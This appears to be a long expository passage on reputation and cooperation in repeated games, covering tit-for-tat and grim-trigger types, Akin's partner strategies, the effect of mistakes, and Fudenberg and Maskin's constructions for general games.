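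Fudenberg and Maskin use the same comparison in a version where either player might be the type. Each player then has the same reason to cooperate as player 2, and both cooperate while at least 250 rounds remain. Their theorem covers any outcome that gives every player more than they would get in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In a general game, Fudenberg and Maskin have to choose what follows a deviation, and they select the equilibrium in which everyone returns to that Nash equilibrium. They don't need to choose in the prisoner's dilemma, because only mutual defection can follow a deviation.

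The figure of 250 is also higher than necessary. The proof compares the best case for defecting with the worst case for cooperating, but these can't both occur, because the first requires player 1 to cooperate in the current round and the second requires him to defect. If we compare player 2's two plans move by move against a rational player 1, she loses at most 3 points by cooperating, and loses that much only if he cooperates now and defects in the next round. Against the type, she gains 2k − 4 points by cooperating. She therefore cooperates when ε(2k − 4) > 3(1−ε), which for ε = 0.01 means at least 151 rounds left instead of 250.

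### Why tit-for-tat takes more work

Tit-for-tat is harder to analyse because it forgives. After a defection, player 2 can restore cooperation by cooperating once while player 1 punishes her, so over a long game she might defect many times. To pass for the tit-for-tat type, a rational player 1 must also punish and forgive when that type would.

In Kreps and colleagues' model, once a rational player 1 makes a move that tit-for-tat would not have made, both players know that he is rational, and backward induction leads them to defect to the end. So if player 2 defects, a rational player 1 always defects in the next round, because cooperating would lose him points immediately and also reveal that he is rational.

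This step assumes that the type can play only tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues note that the theorem also holds, with a slightly longer proof, if the type can play any strategy but strongly prefers tit-for-tat.

Player 1's reputation for playing tit-for-tat is worth more when more rounds remain. Player 2 can always cooperate until player 1 defects without provocation, and, as in the grim-trigger case, her advantage over mutual defection then grows in proportion to the number of rounds left. A rational player 1 who plays tit-for-tat gets almost as much as she does, since a tit-for-tat player is never more than T − S points behind. If he instead reveals that he is rational, he gains at most T − P, and only once. He therefore plays tit-for-tat with certainty when enough rounds remain.

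Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0, mutual cooperation gives 1, the temptation payoff is a and the sucker's payoff is b. If ε is the prior probability of a reciprocator, the player plays tit-for-tat whenever more than (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε rounds are left. Rescaling the running example gives a = 2 and b = −½, so the threshold is 6/ε + 2, which is 62 rounds for a prior of 0.1 and 602 for a prior of 0.01.

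Until then, player 2 is in effect playing against tit-for-tat, and her belief stays at ε because both types of player 1 act alike. If she defects once and then returns to cooperating, she gets 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, a loss of 1 point. She always loses something this way when 2R > T + S. She could secure full cooperation up to the threshold by cooperating, so in equilibrium her losses can't exceed what she might recover in the rounds after the threshold. This limits how often she defects, and player 1 answers each of her defections with one of his own. In the running example, the bound is about 330 uncooperative rounds in total when ε is 0.1, and about 3,200 when ε is 0.01. In an equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated, all uncooperative rounds fall within the last 63 or 603 rounds, respectively.

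Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose. In their example, a = 1.5, b = −1, and player 2 is certain that player 1 plays tit-for-tat. The formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, though player 2 should defect only in the last one.

### The end phase

Kreps and colleagues found the last rounds too complex to describe in full when the players move simultaneously. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) solved a simpler version and used it in a laboratory experiment. In each round one player moves first, and the other sees the move before replying. The second mover might be a tit-for-tat type, who copies the first mover's move within the same round. This game has a unique sequential equilibrium, so we can follow it round by round.

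Cox and colleagues used payoffs of 12, 7, 4 and 0, but their method works equally well with 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the last round, a rational second mover always defects. The first mover gets 1 for certain if she defects. If she cooperates, she gets 3 if the second mover is a reciprocator and 0 if not. She therefore cooperates only if she believes the probability that the second mover is a reciprocator is at least 1/3.

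With two rounds left, the first mover needs less confidence that the second mover is a reciprocator in order to cooperate, because a rational second mover may also cooperate to protect his reputation. She is indifferent when the total chance of a cooperative reply is 1/3. If he does cooperate, her belief that he is a reciprocator triples by Bayes' rule, because that reply had a 1/3 chance. A belief of 1/9 with two rounds left can therefore rise to the 1/3 she needs in the last round. The same reasoning for earlier rounds gives a threshold of (1/3)^t with t rounds left, or (4/7)^t with Cox and colleagues' own payoffs.

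A rational second mover cooperates for certain as long as the first mover's belief that he is a reciprocator meets the threshold for the next round. When her belief is below that threshold, he defects just often enough that a cooperative reply raises it exactly to the threshold. The table shows the last rounds of a 100-round game with a prior of 0.1, including her belief at the start of each round if nobody has defected.

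| Round | First mover's belief in the type | Chance that the first mover cooperates | Chance that a rational second mover replies with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 97 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 98 | 0.1 | 1 | 8/9 |
| 99 | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

If the second mover is rational, each player has exactly a one-half chance of being the first to defect. Cooperation ends for good after that first defection. A second mover who answers cooperation with defection shows that he is rational. If the first mover defects, both types of second mover reply with defection, so her belief that he is a reciprocator doesn't change. The belief she needs in order to cooperate keeps rising, so she never cooperates again.

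The first mover randomises in rounds 99 and 100 to keep a rational second mover indifferent. In round 98, defecting earns him 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over the last three rounds. If he cooperates, he gets 3 immediately, then 6 over the last two rounds if she cooperates in round 99 and 2 if she doesn't. She cooperates with probability one half, so his expected total is also 7. In general, her probability of cooperating is (T−R)/(T−P), the same as the patience threshold for grim trigger in an indefinitely repeated game. In both cases, the chance of cooperation in the next round deters a player from defecting in this one.

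The simple proof greatly overstates the length of the end phase. The thresholds in this game are the same if the possible type plays grim trigger, and the argument from the previous proof then shows that the first mover cooperates when ε(2k + 1) > 1. For a prior of 0.01, this guarantees her cooperation only while at least 50 rounds remain, but in the actual equilibrium nobody defects before the last 5 rounds. For a prior of one in a million, at least 500,000 rounds must remain for the guarantee to hold, but the actual end phase lasts 13. The simple bound grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the true length grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, because each risky round that passes without a defection multiplies the probability she assigns to the type.

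The first mover also defects from the start if the game is too short for the prior. With three rounds left, the threshold is 1/27, so a prior of 0.03 is too low for her to cooperate at the start of a three-round game. In a ten-round game, she cooperates at the start if the prior is above roughly 1 in 59,000.

The same logarithm appears in Wolitzky's description of the chain-store game. An established firm faces a series of possible competitors, each of whom decides once whether to enter its market. The firm usually prefers accommodating a competitor to fighting, but with a small probability ε it is a tough type that always fights. In every sequential equilibrium, competitors stay out until a final stretch whose length is proportional to the logarithm of 1/ε and does not depend on the number of competitors.

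### What the players must believe about each other

A prior of 0.01 on the grim-trigger type means player 2 is 99% sure that player 1 is rational. Her decision to cooperate depends heavily on how she expects a rational player 1 to respond to a defection. If she thought he would overlook it and keep cooperating, she could earn 5 points a round by defecting, with probability 0.99, and the small chance of meeting the grim-trigger type would hardly matter.

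The first step of the grim-trigger proof rules this out, but only by backward induction. A rational player 1 will not forgive her because he expects her to keep defecting. She will keep defecting because she expects him to do the same, and this reasoning repeats through to the last round. With 250 rounds left, it takes about as many layers of belief as the argument for defecting in every round of the ordinary game. Doubt about player 1's type blocks backward induction only until someone defects. After that, backward induction applies in full, and the players cooperate until near the end because they fear this.

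Player 1 has no doubts about player 2. He imitates the reciprocator only because he knows that she has doubts about him and will respond to them rationally. It is even enough for him to think she might have doubts. Kreps and colleagues show this with three possible states of the world, to which we can assign illustrative probabilities.

1. Player 1 is a tit-for-tat type (1%).
2. Player 1 is rational, and player 2 does not know it (1%).
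3. Player 1 is rational, and player 2 knows it (98%).

Player 2 cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2, and a rational player 1 cannot distinguish state 2 from state 3. Suppose the true state is 3, where both players are rational and each knows that the other is. Player 1 thinks there is about a 1% chance that player 2 is unsure whether he is rational, so he plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her. She knows he is rational but pretends to be deceived, because she also earns more that way. The players again cooperate until near the end.

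With a fourth state, player 1 can know that player 2 knows he is not a tit-for-tat type. Her doubt about whether he knows this is enough to sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues extend this pattern to any number of layers of knowledge. Cooperation breaks down only if it is common knowledge that player 1 is not a tit-for-tat type, which means that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

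### Players who may enjoy cooperating

No set of single-round payoffs, added up over the game, would make a player always copy the other's last move, as a tit-for-tat type does. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a second model, in which the players are uncertain only about each other's payoffs within a round. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. In the running example, such a player might value the temptation at 2 instead of 5. This player would rather cooperate with a cooperator, for 3 instead of 2, but defect against a defector, for 1 instead of 0.

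This model has a sequential equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects early, the other takes it as proof that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both defect from then on. Kreps and colleagues leave out the details, which are again complicated near the end of the game.

The result is weaker than the tit-for-tat theorem partly because it requires both players to be in doubt about each other, whereas with tit-for-tat it is enough for one player to be in doubt. Suppose everybody knows that player 1 has ordinary payoffs. He will then defect in the last round, and even a player 2 who enjoys cooperation will defect against him. Both foresee this in the round before, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round.

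More seriously, the model also has sequential equilibria without lasting cooperation. Even two players who are certain they both enjoy cooperating may defect for ever, because each does best to defect if the other defects. Kreps and colleagues suggest that one might favour the cooperative equilibrium because it is efficient, but they can't guarantee the players will reach it. The model therefore meets only the weak requirement that some equilibrium be cooperative.

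A tit-for-tat type avoids this problem because it cooperates in round 1 whatever it expects from the other player, and then answers each cooperative move by cooperating in the next round. Player 2 can therefore always test for the type by cooperating, and she knows what she will gain if she finds it. She has no such assurance with a player who merely enjoys mutual cooperation. That player cooperates only when expecting cooperation, so pessimistic expectations on both sides can be self-fulfilling.

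Weinstein and Yildiz showed that tit-for-tat types can arise from uncertainty about the payoffs within a round, provided that some players are unsure even of their own. Changing a player's payoffs for single rounds can produce only two fixed rules, always cooperate and always defect, and neither has any effect on rational players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weinstein and Yildiz instead construct a "twin" of the tit-for-tat type. The twin can make any move and maximises an ordinary sum of payoffs, but its beliefs make tit-for-tat the only plan that makes sense. It thinks its choice of plan will matter much only if the opponent is one of several very rare types, so it chooses the plan with them in mind. The ordinary rational players face the same situation as in the original model, so they behave the same way.

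The construction requires many extra types with complicated beliefs, especially when the game is long, and some types' payoffs must differ substantially from those of a prisoner's dilemma. If everybody knows that the payoffs are very close to the original ones, the only sequential equilibrium is to defect in every round, however long the game. Weinstein and Yildiz leave open how far a similar construction could work if every player knew their own payoffs.

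## Which types work in every prisoner's dilemma

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both keep rational players cooperating in the running example, where T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A rule that works in every prisoner's dilemma must keep them cooperating for any payoffs with T > R > P > S.

The definition of working also covers every prior, including priors close to 1. If some reply to a rule earns player 2 more than R a round in the long run, she will use it instead of cooperating once she is confident enough that player 1 follows the rule. We can therefore test a rule by assuming she is certain player 1 follows it and asking whether steady cooperation is her best long-run reply.

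### The best reply to each rule

Always cooperating fails in every prisoner's dilemma, because she gets T a round by defecting.

Against tit-for-tat, player 2's last move determines what player 1 does next. She can cooperate throughout for R a round, defect throughout for P, or alternate, which earns her T and S in turn. Steady cooperation is best if T + S < 2R. With T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, alternating gives her an average of 4 a round instead of 3. If her prior on tit-for-tat is 0.9, her expected payoff from alternating is at least 3.6 a round, even if she would get 0 against a rational player 1. Mutual cooperation is not efficient with these payoffs, so player 1 gains from the alternation too.

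Win-stay, lose-shift is easier to exploit. If player 2 always defects, she exploits player 1 every other round, and both get P in the other rounds. She averages (T + P)/2, so steady cooperation is strictly best for her only if T + P < 2R. In the running example, T + P = 2R, so she averages 3 a round whether she always cooperates or always defects, but player 1's average falls from 3 to 0.5 if she always defects. If P is 2 instead of 1, she averages 3.5 by always defecting, although mutual cooperation is still efficient.

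Under fixed-length punishment, a defection brings her T once and then P for k rounds. Cooperating is better if T + kP < (k + 1)R, or

T − R < k(R − P).

For k = 1 this is the condition for win-stay, lose-shift. Longer punishments deter defection in more games, but no fixed k works in all of them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 2.9 and 0, a ten-round punishment lowers a defector's payoff by only 0.1 a round, so she gets 5 + 29 = 34 over eleven rounds, against 33 from cooperating. A 20-round punishment makes her indifferent, and for any longer one, defection becomes profitable again if P is close enough to R.

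Grim trigger leaves her with at most P a round after a defection, so steady cooperation is always the best long-run reply.

| Rule | Best alternative to steady cooperation | Steady cooperation is best if | Payoffs where it fails | Alternative against cooperation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | T | never | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 against 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | (T + S)/2 or P | T + S < 2R | 8, 3, 1, 0 | 4 against 3 |
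| Win-stay, lose-shift | (T + P)/2 | T + P < 2R | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 3.5 against 3 |
| Punish for k rounds | (T + kP)/(k + 1) | T − R < k(R − P) | 5, 3, 2.9, 0 for k = 10 | 3.09 against 3 |
| Grim trigger | P | always | none | – |

### When the rule has only a small prior

When player 2 gives a rule only a small prior ε, a good reply to the known rule is necessary but may not be enough. It is enough for grim trigger, because the earlier proof for that type uses only T > R > P > S. Grim trigger therefore works in every prisoner's dilemma, if we count mutual cooperation as the cooperative outcome. However, the bound on uncooperative rounds can be very large. With a prior of 0.01, it is 250 in the running example but nearly 5,000 when P is 2.9. Grim trigger also limits both players to 3 a round when T, R, P and S are 8, 3, 1 and 0, although they could average 4 by taking turns defecting.

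For tit-for-tat, the theorem by Kreps and colleagues assumes 2R > T + S, which is exactly the condition in the table.

Their proof doesn't carry over to the other two rules. One step relies on a tit-for-tat player never being more than T − S points behind, so that player 1 gets at least what player 2 can secure, minus T − S. Against a constant defector, a follower of win-stay, lose-shift falls another T − S behind every second round, and a follower of k-round punishment does so every k + 1 rounds. For these rules, the conditions in the table are necessary, but proving them sufficient would need a different argument.

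### Partner strategies

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a general test for rules that depend only on the previous round. As before, p₁ to p₄ are a follower's chances of cooperating after mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting and mutual defection. Akin assumes 2R > T + S and looks at average payoffs over infinitely many rounds. He calls a rule good if it always continues mutual cooperation and an opponent can average R or more a round only if both players average exactly R. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, call the same rules partners.

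A rule with p₁ = 1 is a partner exactly when

(T − R)p₃ < (R − S)(1 − p₂) and

(T − R)p₄ < (R − P)(1 − p₂).

The proof starts by counting how often a follower changes moves. Over a long game, a follower must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as from defecting to cooperating, give or take one. Let v₂ be the share of rounds in which the opponent exploits the follower, v₃ the share in which the follower exploits the opponent, and v₄ the share in which both defect. Since the follower never leaves mutual cooperation deliberately,

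(1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄.

Compared with steady cooperation, the opponent gains T − R in each round of the first kind and loses R − S and R − P in the others. The average difference is

(T − R)v₂ − (R − S)v₃ − (R − P)v₄.

When we replace v₂ using the previous equation, the two inequalities make the coefficients of v₃ and v₄ negative, so an opponent who defects in more than a vanishing share of rounds gets less than R. The argument holds for opponents with any length of memory.

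The inequalities reproduce the conditions in the table. They reduce to T − R < R − S for tit-for-tat (probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0) and to T − R < R − P for win-stay, lose-shift (probabilities 1, 0, 0 and 1). They always hold for grim trigger.

They also show how forgiving a partner can be. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player cooperates, and with probability q after the other player defects. It is a partner if q is below both 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). In the running example, the limit is one third. With P at 2.9, the limit falls below 5%, and a constant defector would earn about 3.5 a round against a player who forgave 30% of defections.

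Partners need more patience if the game continues only with probability δ. In the running example, Hilbe and colleagues' formulas require δ to be above two thirds for tit-for-tat and above one half for grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift is not a partner in this example at any δ.

The approach extends beyond players who move at the same time and remember only one round. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) reaches the same inequalities, with equality allowed, for players who move at different times in a donation game. In this game, a player pays a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) describes partners that react to the opponent's last several moves.

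*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) covers games with any finite number of actions in which each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and one that depends on the other player's. It considers rules that react only to the opponent's last action. To show that such a rule is an equilibrium against itself, it is enough to check that neither player would gain by switching to one action and repeating it forever. The equilibria are classified by the set of actions that players following the rule use with each other, so a game with three actions has up to seven kinds, one of which is full cooperation.

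### When players make mistakes

Now suppose that each player accidentally makes the opposite of the intended move 1% of the time, and that both follow the same rule. Even if both always intend to cooperate, at least one will defect in about 2% of rounds. The number of uncooperative rounds must therefore grow with the length of the game, so we have to compare the share of such rounds rather than look for a fixed bound K.

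The first mistake comes in round 50 on average, and in half of all games it comes by round 35. After that, two grim-trigger players defect forever, while two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start a run of mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of the tit-for-tat players' moves become equally common.

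Generous tit-for-tat players also start taking turns retaliating, but each retaliation may be the last. If they forgive with probability 0.3, a mistake leads to 3.3 uncooperative rounds on average, including the one with the mistake. Between win-stay, lose-shift players, a mistake leads to two. The player who was exploited switches to defection, and the one who defected by accident repeats a move that earned a high payoff. Both then get low payoffs and switch back to cooperation.

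The following long-run figures use the payoffs of the running example.

| Rule | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.01% | 1.03 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.3 | 94% | 2.97 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 96% | 2.95 |

Pairs of generous players both cooperate slightly less often than pairs of win-stay, lose-shift players, but they earn slightly more. When two generous players don't both cooperate, usually only one defects, and their payoffs average 2.5. When two win-stay, lose-shift players don't both cooperate, they both defect about half the time and earn 1 each.

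Grim trigger is the only rule in the first table that covers all payoffs, but it does worst when players make mistakes. Longer fixed-length punishments likewise deter defection in more games but reduce cooperation when players make mistakes. If both players defect for k rounds after any defection, they cooperate in about 96% of rounds when k is 1, 82% when k is 10 and 33% when k is 100. Compared with k = 1, the longer punishments deter defection even when the temptation is ten or a hundred times as large relative to R − P.

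For rules that remember only one round, Akin's inequalities imply that this trade-off is unavoidable. Consider a rule that is a partner in every prisoner's dilemma with T + S < 2R. We can make (T − R)/(R − P) as large as we like by moving P closer to R, so p₄ must be 0. We can also bring (T − R)/(R − S) as close to 1 as we like, so p₂ + p₃ can't exceed 1. These two conditions are the ones Wang and Lin found for a rule that is never outscored, and a partner must also have p₁ = 1.

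When two players follow such a rule but make rare mistakes, they leave mutual cooperation only after a mistake. Since p₄ = 0, the same is true of mutual defection. A mistake in either state leaves one player exploiting the other. From there, they reach mutual cooperation in the next round with probability p₂p₃ and mutual defection with probability (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). Because p₂ + p₃ is at most 1, mutual cooperation is never the more likely of the two, so the players both cooperate at most half the time. If the rule must also sustain cooperation when T + S > 2R, then p₃ must be 0 as well, and the share of cooperative rounds tends to zero as mistakes become rarer.

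### What a longer memory allows

Players who remember more can partly avoid the trade-off. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched for rules that are never outscored and whose followers cooperate with each other almost all the time when mistakes are very rare. No rule with a one-round memory does both. Eight of the 65,536 deterministic rules with a two-round memory do, as do about 7 trillion of the 18 quintillion with a three-round memory.

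Such rules don't need adjusting to the payoffs as long as 2R > T + S. Under that condition, the two players' average payoffs can't add up to more than 2R, so an opponent who can't outscore the follower gets at most half of that, or R. Tit-for-tat requires the same condition for the same reason.

Murase and Baek single out a three-round rule that they call CAPRI, after the initials of its five instructions:

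- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish the other player's defection once, then return to cooperation.
- Recover cooperation if somebody cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

A single mistake costs two CAPRI players two rounds, as under win-stay, lose-shift. But an opponent who doesn't accept the punishment faces continued defection.

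The third round of memory prevents an opponent from passing off a second defection as a punishment. Suppose player 2 defects, accepts her punishment, and defects again just as player 1 returns to cooperation. In the last two rounds, player 1 has defected and then cooperated, while player 2 has cooperated and then defected. Player 1 would see the same moves if he had defected by mistake and she were punishing him. With only a two-round memory, he would accept the punishment and cooperate. Over four rounds she would get 5, 0, 5 and 3, a total of 13 instead of the 12 from mutual cooperation, and could then start again. With a three-round memory, he can also see her original defection.

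CAPRI's guarantee holds only when mistakes are very rare. A second mistake during recovery can lead both players into mutual defection, which they leave only when one of them cooperates by accident. If they make mistakes 1% of the time, that takes about 50 rounds. CAPRI also fails when T + S > 2R. For example, if T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an opponent who defects every fourth round and accepts one punishment each time averages 3.5 per round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Any rule that forgives every defection on the same fixed terms has this problem, because a high enough T makes defecting worth the punishment.

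### Win-stay, lose-shift in other games

Players using win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) only need to know their own last move and whether it gave a high payoff. They don't need to know which of the other player's moves counts as cooperation. *Pavlov Generalizes* argues that this makes the rule easier to extend to unfamiliar games than tit-for-tat, an advantage that doesn't show up in a comparison within the prisoner's dilemma.

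But a follower needs to know what counts as a win. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold lies between R and P, but in other games it is less obvious. *Pavlov Generalizes* adopts a method from work by Marden, Young and Pao that needs no fixed threshold. Each player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its last action, apart from occasional experiments, and usually becomes discontent if its payoff changes. A discontent player acts at random, and the better its payoff in a round, the more likely it is to become content.

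If players experiment rarely enough, they eventually spend most of their time on the actions with the highest total payoff. This can take a very long time, because they settle only when everybody happens to become content at the same time. In the meantime they act almost at random, and an opponent has little reason to treat them well. If they settle more easily, an opponent can give them only poor payoffs and wait for them to become content.

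Maximising the total doesn't guarantee cooperation either. With payoffs of 8, 3, 1 and 0, the highest total in a single round is 8, when one player exploits the other and gets 8 while the other gets nothing. Players who follow the method would mostly repeat that outcome in the long run, although the exploited player could get at least 1 per round by always defecting.

Other extensions stay closer to the original rule. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) studied groups whose members can contribute to a shared pool. They found that players often evolved a rule of contributing only if everybody or nobody contributed in the previous round. With two players, this rule is win-stay, lose-shift. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* discusses a longer version, in which players contribute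 only if they all made the same choice in each of the last k rounds. A defection then leads to k rounds of punishment before everybody cooperates again.

In *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Romero (2011) considers players who may misperceive each other's actions. Win-stay, lose-shift is essentially the only equilibrium that leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when their strategies can have only two internal states. It is also an equilibrium in many other two-player, two-action games.

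### Letting evolution choose the rule

A strategy that is a good partner may still do badly against a particular set of rivals. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) analysed 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well in every setting.

Martin Nowak's *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, from August 2026, instead let populations find a strategy for each game. Nowak fixed R at 1 and P at 0 and varied the other two payoffs, with S = u and T = 1 + v. Both u and v ranged from −8 to 8, which gave 289 games of four kinds:

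| Game | Payoffs | Best move in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | u < 0, v > 0 | Defect |
| Snowdrift | u > 0, v > 0 | Do the opposite of the other player |
| Stag hunt | u < 0, v < 0 | Do the same as the other player |
| Harmony | u > 0, v < 0 | Cooperate |

In each generation, every player chose a random partner for an infinitely repeated game. Players then either switched to a random new strategy or compared their total payoff with another player's, and were more likely to copy a higher scorer. New strategies often had probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1, but never exactly either, so every player occasionally deviated.

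In small populations of 100 players, with one new strategy per 10,000 updates, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and one new strategy per 100 updates, strategies with a one-round memory reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony game, but not in most snowdrift games. Strategies with a two-round memory reached it in all 289 games. Where taking turns gave a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, players learned to take turns, whereas grim trigger would have given them only the payoff of mutual cooperation.

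Akin's inequalities help explain why a one-round memory was enough in the prisoner's dilemmas. No strategy that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection (p₄ > 0) is a partner under all payoffs, but each game with T + S < 2R has some partners that do. For example, when T = 9, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −8, a player who always defects after being exploited can cooperate after mutual defection with a probability of up to one in eight and still be a partner.

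In snowdrift games, populations with a one-round memory fell into what Nowak calls the Hold-trap. Two players can take turns by swapping roles every round or by holding the same roles for long periods. Against random opponents, holding earns more, so it spreads early. But unless T and S are equal, players gain by insisting on the better role, and the insistent players can no longer coordinate well. Once they dominate, players who swap every round can't invade. Populations that began with swapping strategies kept the maximum payoff, so a one-round memory could sustain efficient play, even though populations that began with random strategies rarely reached it.

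Larger populations helped cooperation most in donation games where cooperating brought little net benefit. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.99, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500 but reached roughly 91% with 100,000 players. Reciprocators in small populations tend to drift towards forgiving too much, which lets defectors return. A large population can hold a more varied mix of strategies, which slows this drift.

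Cooperation collapsed when the cost rose from 0.997 to 0.998, even with 10,000 players. At 0.997, Akin's inequalities allow a partner to return to cooperation after mutual defection only about 0.3% of the time. Very strong selection also reduced cooperation, because players who nearly always copied the higher scorer became stuck in defection. In some games, raising the minimum chance of an unintended move from 0.01% to about 1% reduced it too. At a 1% error rate, two tit-for-tat players both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds.

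## General games: types made to fit one game

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger specify when to cooperate and when to defect, so neither applies directly to a game whose moves aren't divided into cooperation and defection. Fudenberg and Maskin handle general games by designing a new behavioural type for each outcome they want to support. They prove that such types exist in any two-player game, for any feasible payoffs that give both players more than their minmax payoffs. However small the probability of meeting one of these types, a long enough game has a sequential equilibrium whose average payoffs are as close to the chosen ones as we like.

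### A type built around a target

The construction is simplest when the target gives both players more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Each player is a behavioural type with probability ε. This type plays its part of the target until someone deviates, and then plays its part of the Nash equilibrium until the end. In a prisoner's dilemma with mutual cooperation as the target, this rule is grim trigger.

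One example of a game that is not a prisoner's dilemma is between a shop and a regular customer. In each round, the shop chooses high or low quality, and the customer simultaneously chooses the premium or the basic product. The shop's payoff is listed first.

| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Shop provides high quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Shop provides low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

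The shop always earns 1 more from low quality than from high quality. The customer prefers premium if quality is high and basic if it is low. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore low quality and basic, which gives each of them 1, although high quality and premium would give the shop 2 and the customer 3.

Let 2 and 3 be the target, and suppose nobody has deviated with k rounds left. If the shop cuts quality now, it gets at most 3 in this round and 1 in each later one, or k + 2 in total. If it keeps quality high until the customer deviates, it gets 2k from a behavioural customer. A rational customer might deviate immediately, which leaves the shop with 0 now and 1 in each later round, or k − 1. Keeping quality high is certainly better when

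2εk + (1 − ε)(k − 1) > k + 2, which simplifies to ε(k + 1) > 3.

If ε is 0.01, this holds with at least 300 rounds left. The customer has no reason to leave the target if she is sure of high quality, but she gets 0 if she buys premium and the shop cuts quality. For her, the same comparison gives ε(2k + 1) > 2, which holds with at least 100 rounds left. In a 10,000-round game, both therefore keep to the target for at least the first 9,701 rounds, and their average payoffs come within 0.1 of 2 and 3.

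In general, let v be a player's target payoff and y their payoff in the Nash equilibrium. Let b be the most they can get in a round by deviating, and w the least they can get in a round by keeping to the target. The condition becomes

ε(k(v − y) + y − w) > b − w.

The proof therefore guarantees nothing in roughly the last (b − w)/(ε(v − y)) rounds. Halving ε doubles the number of these rounds, and so does halving the gap between the target and the Nash payoff. The number doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game these rounds hardly affect the averages.

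The argument requires much longer games when there are more players. With three players, it relies on the target payoff only when both of the others are behavioural types, so ε² replaces ε. With a prior of ε = 0.01, the final stretch grows from hundreds of rounds to tens of thousands.

### How the type decides the outcome

The same 1% doubt can support very different arrangements between the shop and the customer. In each row of the table, both behavioural types follow the pattern described until somebody deviates, then switch to low quality and basic.

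| Pattern before any deviation | Shop's average | Customer's average | Final stretch without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality and premium in every round | 2 | 3 | about 300 rounds |
| Premium in every round, high quality in two rounds out of five | 2.6 | 1.2 | about 1,000 rounds |
| High quality and premium every tenth round, low quality and basic otherwise | 1.1 | 1.2 | about 3,000 rounds |

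In every sequential equilibrium of this game, each pair of types produces its own pattern of play. After a deviation, the behavioural types play the stage game's only Nash equilibrium, and backward induction leads rational players to do the same. Before a deviation, the payoff comparison holds whatever a rational opponent plans. The third pattern is worse than the first for both the shop and the customer, yet rational players follow it until the final stretch if they think the other player might be a type that follows it.

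The rule in the first row keeps the number of uncooperative rounds below a fixed bound in this game. But someone had to choose the target from the game's payoffs before writing the rule, and would have to do the same for the next game. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that varying the type recovers the whole range of payoffs that the folk theorem allows in infinitely repeated games. Models with slight uncertainty about types seem to make sharper predictions than the folk theorem only because the modeler has already chosen a type.

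### Targets worse than the Nash equilibrium

Fudenberg and Maskin's main theorem also covers targets that give the players less than they would get in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 4 each if both choose A and nothing if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 3. Whatever the other player chooses, A gives a player 1 point more than B, and both players get the highest payoff in the game when both choose A. The minmax payoff is 1, which a player can always secure by choosing A.

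Now take a target of 2 each. In every round, a coin toss that both can see decides which player chooses B while the other chooses A. Returning to the Nash equilibrium after a deviation would now be a reward, so the behavioural type needs a different punishment. Its rule divides the game into three phases:

1. In the main phase, it follows the coin. After any deviation it plays B for three rounds and then returns to the coin. A deviation during those three rounds restarts the punishment.
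2. In a transition of three rounds, it completes any punishment already under way but doesn't start a new one.
3. In the final phase, it plays A, unless only the other player deviated during the transition. In that case it plays B until the end.

In the main phase, a player whose turn it is to choose B can gain 1 point by choosing A. The player then loses an average of 2 points in each of the three rounds of punishment. Rational players join in the punishment, although both get nothing from it, because refusing would make it last longer.

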